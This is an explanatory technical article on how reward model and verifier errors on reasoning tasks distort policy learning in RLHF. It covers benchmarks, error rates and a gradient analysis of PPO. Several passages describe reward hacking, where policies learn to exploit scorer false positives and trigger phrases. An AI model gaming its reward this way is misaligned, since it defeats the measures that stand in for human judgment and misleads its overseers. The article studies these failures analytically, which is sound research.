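# How reward model errors on reasoning tasks distort policy learning in RLHF

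## Learned reward models and how PPO uses them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which responses are better. It suits goals such as helpfulness, which people find easier to recognise when comparing two answers than to define. RLHF uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give responses a numerical score. It then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

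Reward models tend to make errors when the right score is hard to work out. A reader can judge the tone of an email at a glance, but a solution to a competition mathematics problem may contain one wrong sign and otherwise read well, so a model has to follow the argument to score it properly. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, call "the inaccuracy of the intermediate reward model" a major challenge of RLHF, especially on tasks where scoring a response takes complex reasoning.

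### The three stages

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described what became the standard RLHF method. They used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for roughly 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model follows instructions reasonably well, and the later stages start from it.

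The second stage produces the reward model. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number for a prompt and response instead of the next word.

The labels record only which of two responses a person preferred, so the training needs some rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

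$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, $r$ is the reward model's score, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a correct solution and 0.2 to a solution with a sign error. The difference is 1, so the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, or a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the correct solution.

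Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log P$ for each choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picked the correct solution and 1.31 if the labeler missed the slipped sign and picked the flawed one. A mistaken label therefore moves the scores in the wrong direction, and it moves them more than a correct label would, because the model gives the mistaken choice a lower probability.

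The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes no probability. A score of 1.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt, and does not by itself indicate that a response is correct or good.

In the third stage, the fine-tuned language model is trained further and is now called the policy, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the scores. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this stage, with no human labels.

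### What "intermediate" means

No person judges the responses in the third stage, so the labelers' knowledge reaches the policy only through the reward model. The reward model is "intermediate" because it sits between the preference data and the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the word in the same sense when describing direct alignment algorithms, which update the policy directly from preference pairs without "an intermediate reward model".

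"Intermediate" describes where a reward model sits in the pipeline, so the term applies both to a model that reads only the finished response and to one that grades it line by line. Readers may instead take it to refer to the intermediate steps of a solution, which are what process reward models score.

### The objective and one PPO iteration

The third stage maximises the following quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

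The first term is the average score that the reward model $r_\phi$ gives to responses sampled from the policy $\pi_\theta$. The second is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ it started as. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

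The formula does not include the score the designers want. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write this score as a separate, unknown function, here called the true reward. For a mathematics problem, it might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The hope, as they put it, is that raising the expected reward model score also raises the expected true reward.

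Lambert derives the objective's optimal policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$. This gives a rough idea of how much a reward model error can matter. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the reward model scores one flawed solution 0.3 too high, the optimal policy makes that solution $e^{0.3/0.1} \approx 20$ times more likely, relative to any other response, than it would be with the right score. Training may not reach this optimum, but because the error is in an exponent, even a modest one can matter a good deal if optimisation goes on long enough. A larger $\beta$ reduces the effect of errors, but it also reduces the effect of genuine improvements.

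Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to approach this optimum. In each iteration, the current policy samples responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, and PPO subtracts the KL penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word). A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward to expect. The difference between the actual and predicted reward gives the advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse than expected a response or token turned out. PPO then makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely, but limits how far one round of updates can push in that direction. It then discards the batch and samples again from the updated policy.

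The reward model gives PPO a single score at the end of each response. A solution of several hundred tokens gets only one score, even if nine of its steps are sound and one is bad.

Over many iterations the policy can drift towards responses that the reward model overrates. This leads to reward hacking, in which the policy's reward keeps rising while its true performance stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score is the wrong target. Lambert cites a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues observed this pattern. They split a preference dataset in two, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further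 gains on that reward model no longer came with gains on the other.

### Outcome reward models, process reward models and verifiers

Reasoning tasks have their own kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model scores a whole response, typically by estimating whether its final answer is correct, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains both kinds as text generators. Its outcome model receives a problem and a solution and outputs yes or no to indicate whether the answer is correct. Its process model labels every step correct or incorrect and then gives a final verdict.

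The term "outcome reward model" is used loosely. Lambert notes that the earliest such models predicted correctness after every token, and that others apply the name to any model that predicts whether a response is right. Some researchers also use it for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, which Lambert considers technically wrong. The broad sense, in which an outcome reward model gives each response a single score, is enough for tracing how reward errors affect the policy.

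Neither kind is a substitute for knowing the answer. When the answer is known or can be tested for, a verifier, which is any checker that marks a response right or wrong, can be used instead. It may be a rule that extracts the final number from a solution and compares it with a reference, so that a response giving 77 as the sum of the primes below 20 earns a reward of 1. It may also be a set of unit tests that runs a program on known inputs, or a trained model that classifies the response as right or wrong.

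Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with such a check. Lambert and coauthors coined the name in 2024, and DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, popularised the method in 2025. RLVR often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of those whose reward is above the group's average.

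Reasoning work still uses learned reward models. The last stage of DeepSeek R1's training combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes learned outcome and process models as a supplement to correctness checks, which do not measure partial progress.

Verifiers also make mistakes, and because their verdicts are binary, the mistakes come in two types. A false positive rewards a wrong response, such as a buggy program that passes because the tests never reach the bug. A false negative withholds the reward from a correct response, such as an answer of 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2 and the rule compares characters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines the false positive rate as the share of wrong responses that the verifier rewards, and the false negative rate as the share of correct responses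 that it rejects. It also points out that these rates depend on what counts as correct. If the true reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, rewarding a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

### How far findings from RLVR apply to learned reward models

Much of the recent evidence on reward errors comes from RLVR, because an experimenter with a reliable check can corrupt a known share of the rewards and measure the effect. This is harder to do with a learned reward model because it already makes errors that nobody has fully identified.

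Some of this evidence should transfer to learned reward models, because PPO and GRPO work with either source of reward, and the source of a score does not affect how it is used in the advantage calculation. If a false positive from a sloppy unit test makes a wrong program more likely, the same reward from a learned model would too. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that errors mostly slow training and do not change where it ends up, as long as the verifier rewards correct responses more often than wrong ones. This argument does not require the verifier to be a rule, and it applies most directly to learned models with yes-or-no outputs, like the outcome model in *ScalePRM*.

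Most reward models trained on preferences output a continuous score, so they have no false positive rate until somebody picks a threshold, and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural one. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model puts in the right order, but it ignores how far apart the scores are. If one reward model gives a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, both rank the pair correctly, but the first provides a gap forty times wider for the policy update. Razin and colleagues argue that reward variance, the spread of scores over the responses a policy is likely to produce, matters separately from accuracy. With a binary verifier the question hardly comes up, because the spread follows directly from the share of responses it rewards.

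The pattern of the errors is a bigger worry. When an experimenter flips 20% of the rewards at random, the errors depend on nothing about the response except whether it is correct. The errors a reward model learns from preference data probably depend on other features too. If labelers liked long, confident answers, the model will tend to overrate long, confident wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* observes that a policy can learn to trigger systematic errors like this one, but not random errors. Experiments with random flips may therefore make learned reward models look safer than they are.

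The two settings also differ in how they restrain the policy. Lambert reports that many RLVR recipes for reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, while RLHF normally keeps it. Without the penalty, a policy can move further towards a reward error, so in this respect RLVR may be more vulnerable than RLHF.

### Where the errors come from

Zhang and colleagues name three general sources of error in reward models.

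One source of reward model error is misspecified preferences, where either the model of human choice is wrong or what people choose is not what the designers want. Bradley–Terry compresses everything a labeler cares about into a single number per response. If labelers reward clear presentation as well as correctness, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will still give a wrong proof some credit for being clearly presented.

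Another source of reward model error is wrong or ambiguous labels. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the preferences of their training labelers with 72.4% accuracy, about as well as one labeler predicts another. Those prompts were mostly writing, brainstorming and general questions, where disagreement may be a matter of taste. A reasoning problem often has a correct answer, and a labeler who cannot follow the solution may label it incorrectly.

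The remaining source is poor generalization, meaning that the reward model does worse on cases unlike its training data. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose choices were not used in training, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.6%. This drop is small, but it reflects only a change of labelers. During reinforcement learning the responses change too, because the policy is updated while the reward model usually stays fixed. Razin and colleagues stress that the reward model then scores on-policy responses, meaning those sampled from the current policy, which may differ greatly from the responses in its training set or in a benchmark.

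Zhang and colleagues accept that the reward model is inaccurate and try to learn a better policy anyway by discarding the responses whose scores are least reliable. During PPO, a reward model error could train the policy to reason badly, merely slow its progress, cancel out over thousands of samples, or even help. Whether this or any other remedy is worth the effort depends on which errors have which of these effects, and how large the effects are when the reward model has to judge several steps of reasoning.

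## Measurements of how often reward models misjudge reasoning

Zhang and colleagues give an example of a wrong program that their reward model scored high. The program should convert a fraction to a decimal string, with any repeating digits in parentheses, so 1/3 should become 0.(3). It uses long division, adding each new digit to a list and recording the position at which each remainder first appears. When a remainder recurs, the digits have begun to repeat, so the program inserts an opening parenthesis at the position recorded for that remainder.

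The mistake is that the list already contains the decimal point, which the position counter ignores. On 1/3, the program runs like this:

1. The integer part is 0 and the remainder is 1. The list holds only the decimal point, and the counter is at 0.
2. The program records remainder 1 at position 0. It multiplies the remainder by 10, divides by 3 and adds the digit 3 to the list, which leaves a remainder of 1 again.
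3. Remainder 1 is already on record at position 0, so the program inserts the opening parenthesis there, in front of the decimal point, and adds the closing one at the end.

The output is 0(.3). For 1/6, the output is 0.(16) instead of 0.1(6), which is a less obvious error. For fractions whose decimals end, such as 1/2, the faulty line never runs and the output is right. The code looks fine at a glance, and the explanation below it correctly describes where the parenthesis should go. A scorer has to follow the execution to find the bug, and Zhang and colleagues report that even GPT-4 has trouble with it.

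Zhang and colleagues' reward model gave a low score to another correct program. The program leaves the decimal point out of the list and adds it at the end, so it returns 0.(3) for 1/3. They attribute the low score to the program's terse style, which packs several operations into one line.

These cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how common such errors are, but they illustrate why reasoning is hard to score. Surface features are probably much easier to learn than correctness. Clear variable names and tidy steps tend to accompany working code, so a reward model that picks up on them can rank many of its training pairs correctly without tracing how the code runs.

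A single wrong step can also make a long solution wrong. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PRM800K, a widely used set of mathematical solutions with each step labeled, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. Most steps in the wrong solutions must therefore be correct, so scoring based on overall impression will tend to overrate those solutions.

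Reward models also have trouble with pairs in which both responses are flawed. Zhang and colleagues found their reward model less accurate on programming problems from LeetCode contests, especially when both programs contained errors. Such pairs must be common on these problems, because the policy solved 15.2% of them before reinforcement learning, which implies that two of its programs for the same problem would both fail roughly 72% to 85% of the time. If the true reward is 1 for a program that works and 0 otherwise, two failing programs deserve the same score, so any difference between their scores is an error.

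### Ranking accuracy on mathematics, code and chat

Most reward model benchmarks measure ranking accuracy on pairs with a known better response, so guessing gets 50%. The most widely used is RewardBench. RM-Bench is newer and harder. Its pairs differ subtly in content, and it penalises reward models that are swayed by style. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) compared 16 models on both benchmarks. Some are scalar reward models, which output only a number, and others are generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. The table shows RM-Bench results for five of the 16, as percentages.

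| Model | Type | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general model as judge | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | scalar | 67.8 | 57.5 | 53.1 | 92.4 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | scalar | 61.7 | 71.4 | 49.7 | 85.5 |
| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B | generative | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 |
| RightDiff-Qwen3-8B | generative | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 |

On RM-Bench, 14 of the 16 models score lowest on code, and three of them do slightly worse on it than guessing. But 13 of the 16 score higher on mathematics than on chat, so these results don't support the general claim that reward models judge reasoning worse than conversation. RM-Bench's chat pairs are also hard, which may partly explain why mathematics scores are higher.

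ArmoRM's results suggest how much a benchmark can overstate a reward model's ability to judge reasoning. It orders 97.3% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly, but only 57.5% of the mathematics pairs and 53.1% of the code pairs on RM-Bench. The two benchmarks use different problems, so style can't explain the whole drop, but the accuracy of a model that could check solutions should not fall that far.

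Chen and colleagues describe their results, including an overall RM-Bench score of 76.1, as state of the art, but *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had already reported 88.2 in March, also with an 8-billion-parameter model. Small differences between papers mean little, since the same scalar model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scores 73.8 on RM-Bench in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* and 70.9 in *Think Twice* (2025).

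Scores are lower on JudgeBench, which tests objective judgments on complex tasks. The best result that Wu and colleagues list is 73.4, which means more than a quarter of the pairs were judged wrongly. It comes from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model trained on a very large set of preference data.

### Locating the wrong step

A process reward model has to find where a solution goes wrong, which is harder than picking the better of two responses. The standard test is ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions written by language models, in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. A model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy at finding the first wrong step in flawed solutions and its accuracy at recognizing correct solutions, so a model that labels every solution correct scores 0.

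Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, report a score of 75.8 for their own 14-billion-parameter process reward model. In the same comparison, o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, scores 87.9 as a plain judge. Specialised reward models, at least at this size, are therefore well behind the general models of two years ago.

Judging a step is difficult partly because its meaning can depend on later steps. A solver may try something, notice that it fails and turn back, and a checker that has not seen the later steps may mark the abandoned attempt as the first error. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues hid the later steps, their model placed the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases and wrongly in 37.6%. Including the later steps reduced the share placed wrongly to 15.7%.

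ProcessBench is also easy by current standards. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, generated by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a checker cannot just compare final answers. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps, which took over 500 hours. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 has the highest score, 69.7.

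Weaker checkers fail by accepting nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues report the ordinary and harmonic means of each model's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps. For GPT-4.1 these means are 56.2 and 24.7, which imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and about 86% of the wrong ones. All of these checkers date from 2025 or earlier, and current models probably do better.

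A more recent model is still less accurate at locating the first error than at judging individual steps. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 on 100 synthetic chains of symbolic reasoning, each seven to ten steps long. The model classified 94.1% of the steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of the chains. Tests outside mathematics are newer, and *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends step checking to science and logic.

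### How much reasoning before scoring helps

A scalar reward model scores a response directly, so it can't write out a trace like the one for 1/3. A generative reward model can write one before scoring, which should help most with errors that only close checking reveals.

Wu and colleagues provide a fairly clean comparison, because they trained one model to judge both with and without reasoning. It names the better response with its first token unless the prompt ends with an extra trigger word, in which case it reasons first. Reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 80.3% to 88.2% on RM-Bench, about 40% fewer errors, and from 65.1% to 72.4% on JudgeBench, about 21% fewer. The comparison favours reasoning somewhat, since the reinforcement learning stage trained only that mode. Wu and colleagues also compared existing open models and found that generative models do better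 than scalar models on RM-Bench's hard cases but worse on its easy ones.

Reasoning also helps reward models judge individual steps. In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the human labels from PRM800K to train a 7-billion-parameter model to analyse each step before judging it. It scored 70.4 on ProcessBench. A model of the same size trained on PRM800K to score steps directly averages 56.5 across the benchmark's four problem sets (the paper gives this average as 58.5, which doesn't match its figures for the four sets). Reasoning doesn't account for all of the gain, because a much larger model wrote the analyses that R-PRM learned from, and R-PRM's score averages ten analyses per step.

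On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets, R-PRM found the first error in 55.5% of flawed solutions, against 29.8% for the direct scorer, but it passed only 65.6% of correct solutions, against 86.1%. R-PRM is more accurate overall, but it is also stricter, and a good part of its higher F1 comes from missing fewer errors in exchange for rejecting more correct solutions.

More training data can partly substitute for reasoning before scoring. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores steps directly, but it was trained on about 1.8 million examples and beats R-PRM on ProcessBench with a score of 73.5. On JudgeBench, Skywork's scalar model scores slightly higher than Wu and colleagues' reasoning mode, 73.4 to 72.4. Small models may also reason too poorly to benefit from it. In *Think Twice*, the generative JudgeLRM-7B averages 64.3 over three benchmarks, below even the weaker scalar models.

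The benefit can look smaller when the reward model is used to pick an answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a test on grade-school mathematics in which a generative and a scalar reward model with the same base each chose the best of 16 answers. The generative model's choices were right 93.4% of the time and the scalar model's about 91.0%. However, the scalar model's score was already above 90%, which left little room for improvement.

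### False positives and false negatives

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifiers, Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while model judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues, cited in the survey, found that at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule checkers accepted were correct, but that the checkers recognised on average only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they recognised 35% to 58%. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 responses that rule checkers had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The checkers most often rejected these correct responses because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

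Unit tests usually make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. The fraction program would pass a test suite that contained only terminating decimals. The survey reports that the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that extended tests rejected, but only about half of those apparent false positives turned out to be wrong on inspection.

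The table shows how often several scorers reward wrong responses and how often they reject correct ones. The last column is Youden's J, which is one minus the sum of these two error rates. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that rewards correct and wrong responses equally often.

| Scorer | Tested on | False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | MATH-500 answers | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | *Checking the Checkers* |
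| Language model verifier | MATH-500 answers | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | *Checking the Checkers* |
| AceMath-7B-RM | solutions, with artificially corrupted wrong ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | *Checking the Checkers* |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | PRMBench steps | 69.3% | 4.6% | 0.26 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | PRMBench steps | 41.8% | 17.1% | 0.41 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| GenPRM-7B | PRMBench steps | 26.1% | 47.8% | 0.26 | Agrawal and colleagues |

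AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics, is an exception to the tendency of models to accept too many wrong solutions. It rejects nearly two in five correct solutions and accepts only 2.0% of wrong ones. The 2.0% may be optimistic because the wrong solutions were deliberately corrupted, and artificial errors could be easier to spot than those a policy makes itself. Both rates also depend on the threshold the experimenters chose for the model's continuous score.

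Among the process reward models, Qwen-PRM-7B and GenPRM-7B have the same J, but Qwen-PRM-7B tends to accept incorrect steps, while GenPRM-7B, which reasons before judging, tends to reject correct ones, much as R-PRM does. Agrawal and colleagues attribute over-acceptance to the training data. The large majority of steps in it are correct, so a model that learns to label each step separately will lean towards "correct". These rates come from PRMBench, where a language model inserted errors into correct solutions, so they too may differ from the rates on natural errors.

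The direction of a scorer's errors matters even without training. Suppose that a fifth of a model's solutions are correct, and a scorer picks one at random from those it accepts. The pick would be correct 88% of the time with AceMath's error rates, but 38% of the time with those of the language model verifier, whose J is only a little lower. Agrawal and colleagues prove that sampling more solutions does not raise this limit on accuracy as long as there are false positives, whereas false negatives alone only increase the number of samples needed to find a correct solution.

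Some false positives are easy to trigger deliberately, and error rates averaged over ordinary wrong answers would miss them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Zhao and colleagues gave model judges responses consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase such as "Thought Process:". The average false positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Policies have learned to exploit such triggers during training.

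### Harder problems and stronger generators

Step checkers tend to get worse as problems get harder. ProcessBench runs from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (Omni-MATH). In the comparison by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, the F1 score of Llama-3.3-70B falls from 82.9 on the easiest set to 43.0 on the hardest. Nearly all of the drop comes from missed errors. Llama finds the first wrong step in 72.5% of flawed GSM8K solutions but only 28.2% of flawed Omni-MATH ones, while it still passes about nine in ten correct solutions. o1-mini's score falls much less, from 93.2 to 82.4. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' own 14-billion-parameter model hardly changes, scoring 74.7 on the easiest set and 75.3 on the hardest.

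Harder problems can also lead to more false negatives. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of verifiers that judge responses without a reference answer. The verifier rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. This could seriously hamper training, because correct responses to hard problems are rare and are the ones a policy most needs to learn from.

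Zhou and colleagues also varied the model that wrote the responses. As that model got stronger, the verifier's false positive rate, the share of wrong responses that it accepts, rose from 32% to 83%. This is probably because a weak model makes crude mistakes, while a strong model's mistakes are in solutions that otherwise look right.

The total number of wrong responses accepted does not necessarily rise, since a stronger generator also makes fewer mistakes. If the share of wrong responses fell from 60% to 20% over the same range, the number accepted would fall from about 19 to about 17 per 100 responses. But the verifier would then be rewarding five out of six of the remaining mistakes, so its scores would provide little training signal to correct them.

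### What fixed responses leave out

All of these measurements use responses collected in advance rather than sampled from the policy being trained. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of weak and strong generators is a reasonable stand-in for a policy that improves, but it uses separate models rather than one policy optimized against the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* suggests that fixed tests probably understate how many exploitable false positives a policy will produce, and notes that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

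A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs may also be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a generative model's clear advantage in ranking largely disappeared in reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that judges that reasoned first were more accurate but often trained worse policies, although the task was creative writing.

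Rare errors are the hardest for a fixed test to catch. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a pattern that makes the reward model accept a wrong answer. A benchmark of 200 responses has a 98% chance of containing no examples of it. A training run that samples a million responses would include about 100, even if the policy never changed, and each wrong score would feed into an update.

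## How one wrong score changes a PPO update

Policy gradient algorithms such as PPO use scores as weights. For each sampled response $y$, they compute $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ that raises the response's log-probability fastest, and multiply it by the response's score. The average over many responses is the change that raises the expected score fastest. A wrong score gives one response too much or too little weight in this average. The harm depends mostly on whether the errors follow a pattern.

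### The error in the gradient

Write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, $r_\phi(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + e(x,y)$. The gradient then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r^*\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[e\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the update the designers want, and the second is the gradient error.

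If the reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount $c$, the gradient error is zero. The probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so no update can raise them all at once:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = c\sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

In a small sample the terms cancel only roughly, but PPO also subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. If the baseline includes $c$, subtracting it removes $c$ from every advantage. The constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined for each prompt therefore does no harm.

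Suppose the reward model's errors $e$ average zero and are independent of the response. The gradient error is then zero on average, because $\mathbb{E}[e\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = \mathbb{E}[e]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = 0$. Within any one batch, though, the errors don't cancel exactly, so they add variance to the update. Averaging over four times as many responses halves the typical size of this noise.

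Most learned reward models give the same response the same score every time, so sampling that response again doesn't average out the error in its score. The errors act like independent noise only if they cancel across the many different responses the policy produces. Some probably cancel, but a reward model that misjudges one solution will tend to misjudge similar ones in the same direction.

Errors that depend on a feature of the response are worse. Suppose the reward model scores every tidily written solution 0.6 too high. The gradient error is then

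$$\mathbb{E}\big[0.6\cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{tidy}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0.6\,\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{tidy} \mid x)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{tidy}}$ is 1 for tidy solutions and 0 for the rest. The update is the correct one plus a push towards tidiness, and sampling more responses only makes that push more precise. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, draw the same contrast for errors that come from the critic. Variance calls for more samples, while bias can lead an algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

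*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the bias further. The paper studies a different cause of distorted gradients, a training method that implicitly reweights rewards, but the algebra applies to any cause. If $g$ is the true gradient, $\hat u$ the estimate from one batch and $u$ its average over batches, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat u - g\|^2 = (\alpha-1)^2\|g\|^2 + \|r\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\hat u - u\|^2$$

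Here $\alpha g$ is the part of $u$ along the true gradient, and $r$ is the part at right angles to it. The three terms are the scale error, the rotation error and the sampling variance. A scale error with positive $\alpha$ is the mildest, because the update still points the right way. Adam, the usual optimizer, undoes much of a uniform shrinkage by dividing by the recent size of the gradients, although this enlarges the noise along with the signal. The bonus for tidiness produces a rotation error.

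### Four responses to one prompt

An example with invented scores shows scale and rotation errors together. The policy samples four solutions to a problem. Two are correct and two are wrong, and in each pair one is tidy and the other terse. The true reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward.

| Solution | Score | Learned advantage | True advantage |
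|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, tidy | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Correct, terse | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, tidy | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, terse | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Pairing each correct solution with each wrong one gives four pairs. The reward model ranks three of them correctly, so its ranking accuracy is 75%. But the update changes the probabilities of two of the four solutions in the wrong direction, making the terse correct solution less likely and the tidy wrong one more likely.

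The reward model adds 0.2 to a solution's score for being correct and 0.6 for being tidy, so it weights presentation three times as heavily as correctness. Ranking accuracy doesn't reveal this because the model still ranks three of the four pairs correctly. In two of those pairs, the solutions are either both tidy or both terse, and in the third, the correct solution is also the tidy one.

To measure the distortion, suppose that each solution has its own parameter and that all four start out equally likely. The gradient is then proportional to the list of advantages. The learned gradient's component along the true gradient is only a fifth of the true gradient's length ($\alpha = 0.2$). The remaining component favours tidiness and is three times as large as the first, so the update points about 72 degrees away from the true gradient.

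In an idealized update that multiplies each probability by $e^{\text{advantage}}$ and rescales, the true advantages would raise the chance of a correct solution from 50% to 73%. The learned advantages would raise it to only 55% and would raise the chance of a tidy solution to 65%.

If training continued on this prompt with the same scores, the probability of the tidy wrong solution would rise from 25% to about 31% and then fall. Its score of 0.7 is above average at first, but as the tidy correct solution becomes more likely, the average passes 0.7 and the wrong solution's advantage turns negative. The policy ends up correct because a correct solution has the highest score. On a harder problem, where the policy never writes the tidy correct solution, the same reward model would train it to write the tidy wrong one.

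### From the last token back to the first

The example treats each response as one unit, but PPO computes an advantage for every token. Because the reward model scores only the finished response, an error in the score enters at the last token. It reaches the earlier tokens through the critic and the advantage formula.

PPO trains the critic with a squared-error loss, so the critic's best prediction at each token is the average reward still to come. If the scores contain errors, the critic learns the true expected reward plus $b(s)$, the average scoring error over responses that continue from the partial response $s$. This bias can't be detected from the critic's loss, which is computed without the true reward.

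With a well-trained critic, the expected advantage of the token that takes the text from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is its true advantage plus $b(s_{t+1}) - b(s_t)$, where $b(s)$ is the expected reward error given the text $s$. The error therefore changes the expected advantage only of tokens that change the expected error. If solutions that open with a neat heading tend to get inflated scores, the heading gets the extra advantage and the tokens after it get none, because the critic's value estimate already includes the inflation. A good critic removes errors that are constant for a prompt, but it probably makes errors triggered by features such as the heading easier to learn, because it concentrates the extra reward on the tokens that trigger them.

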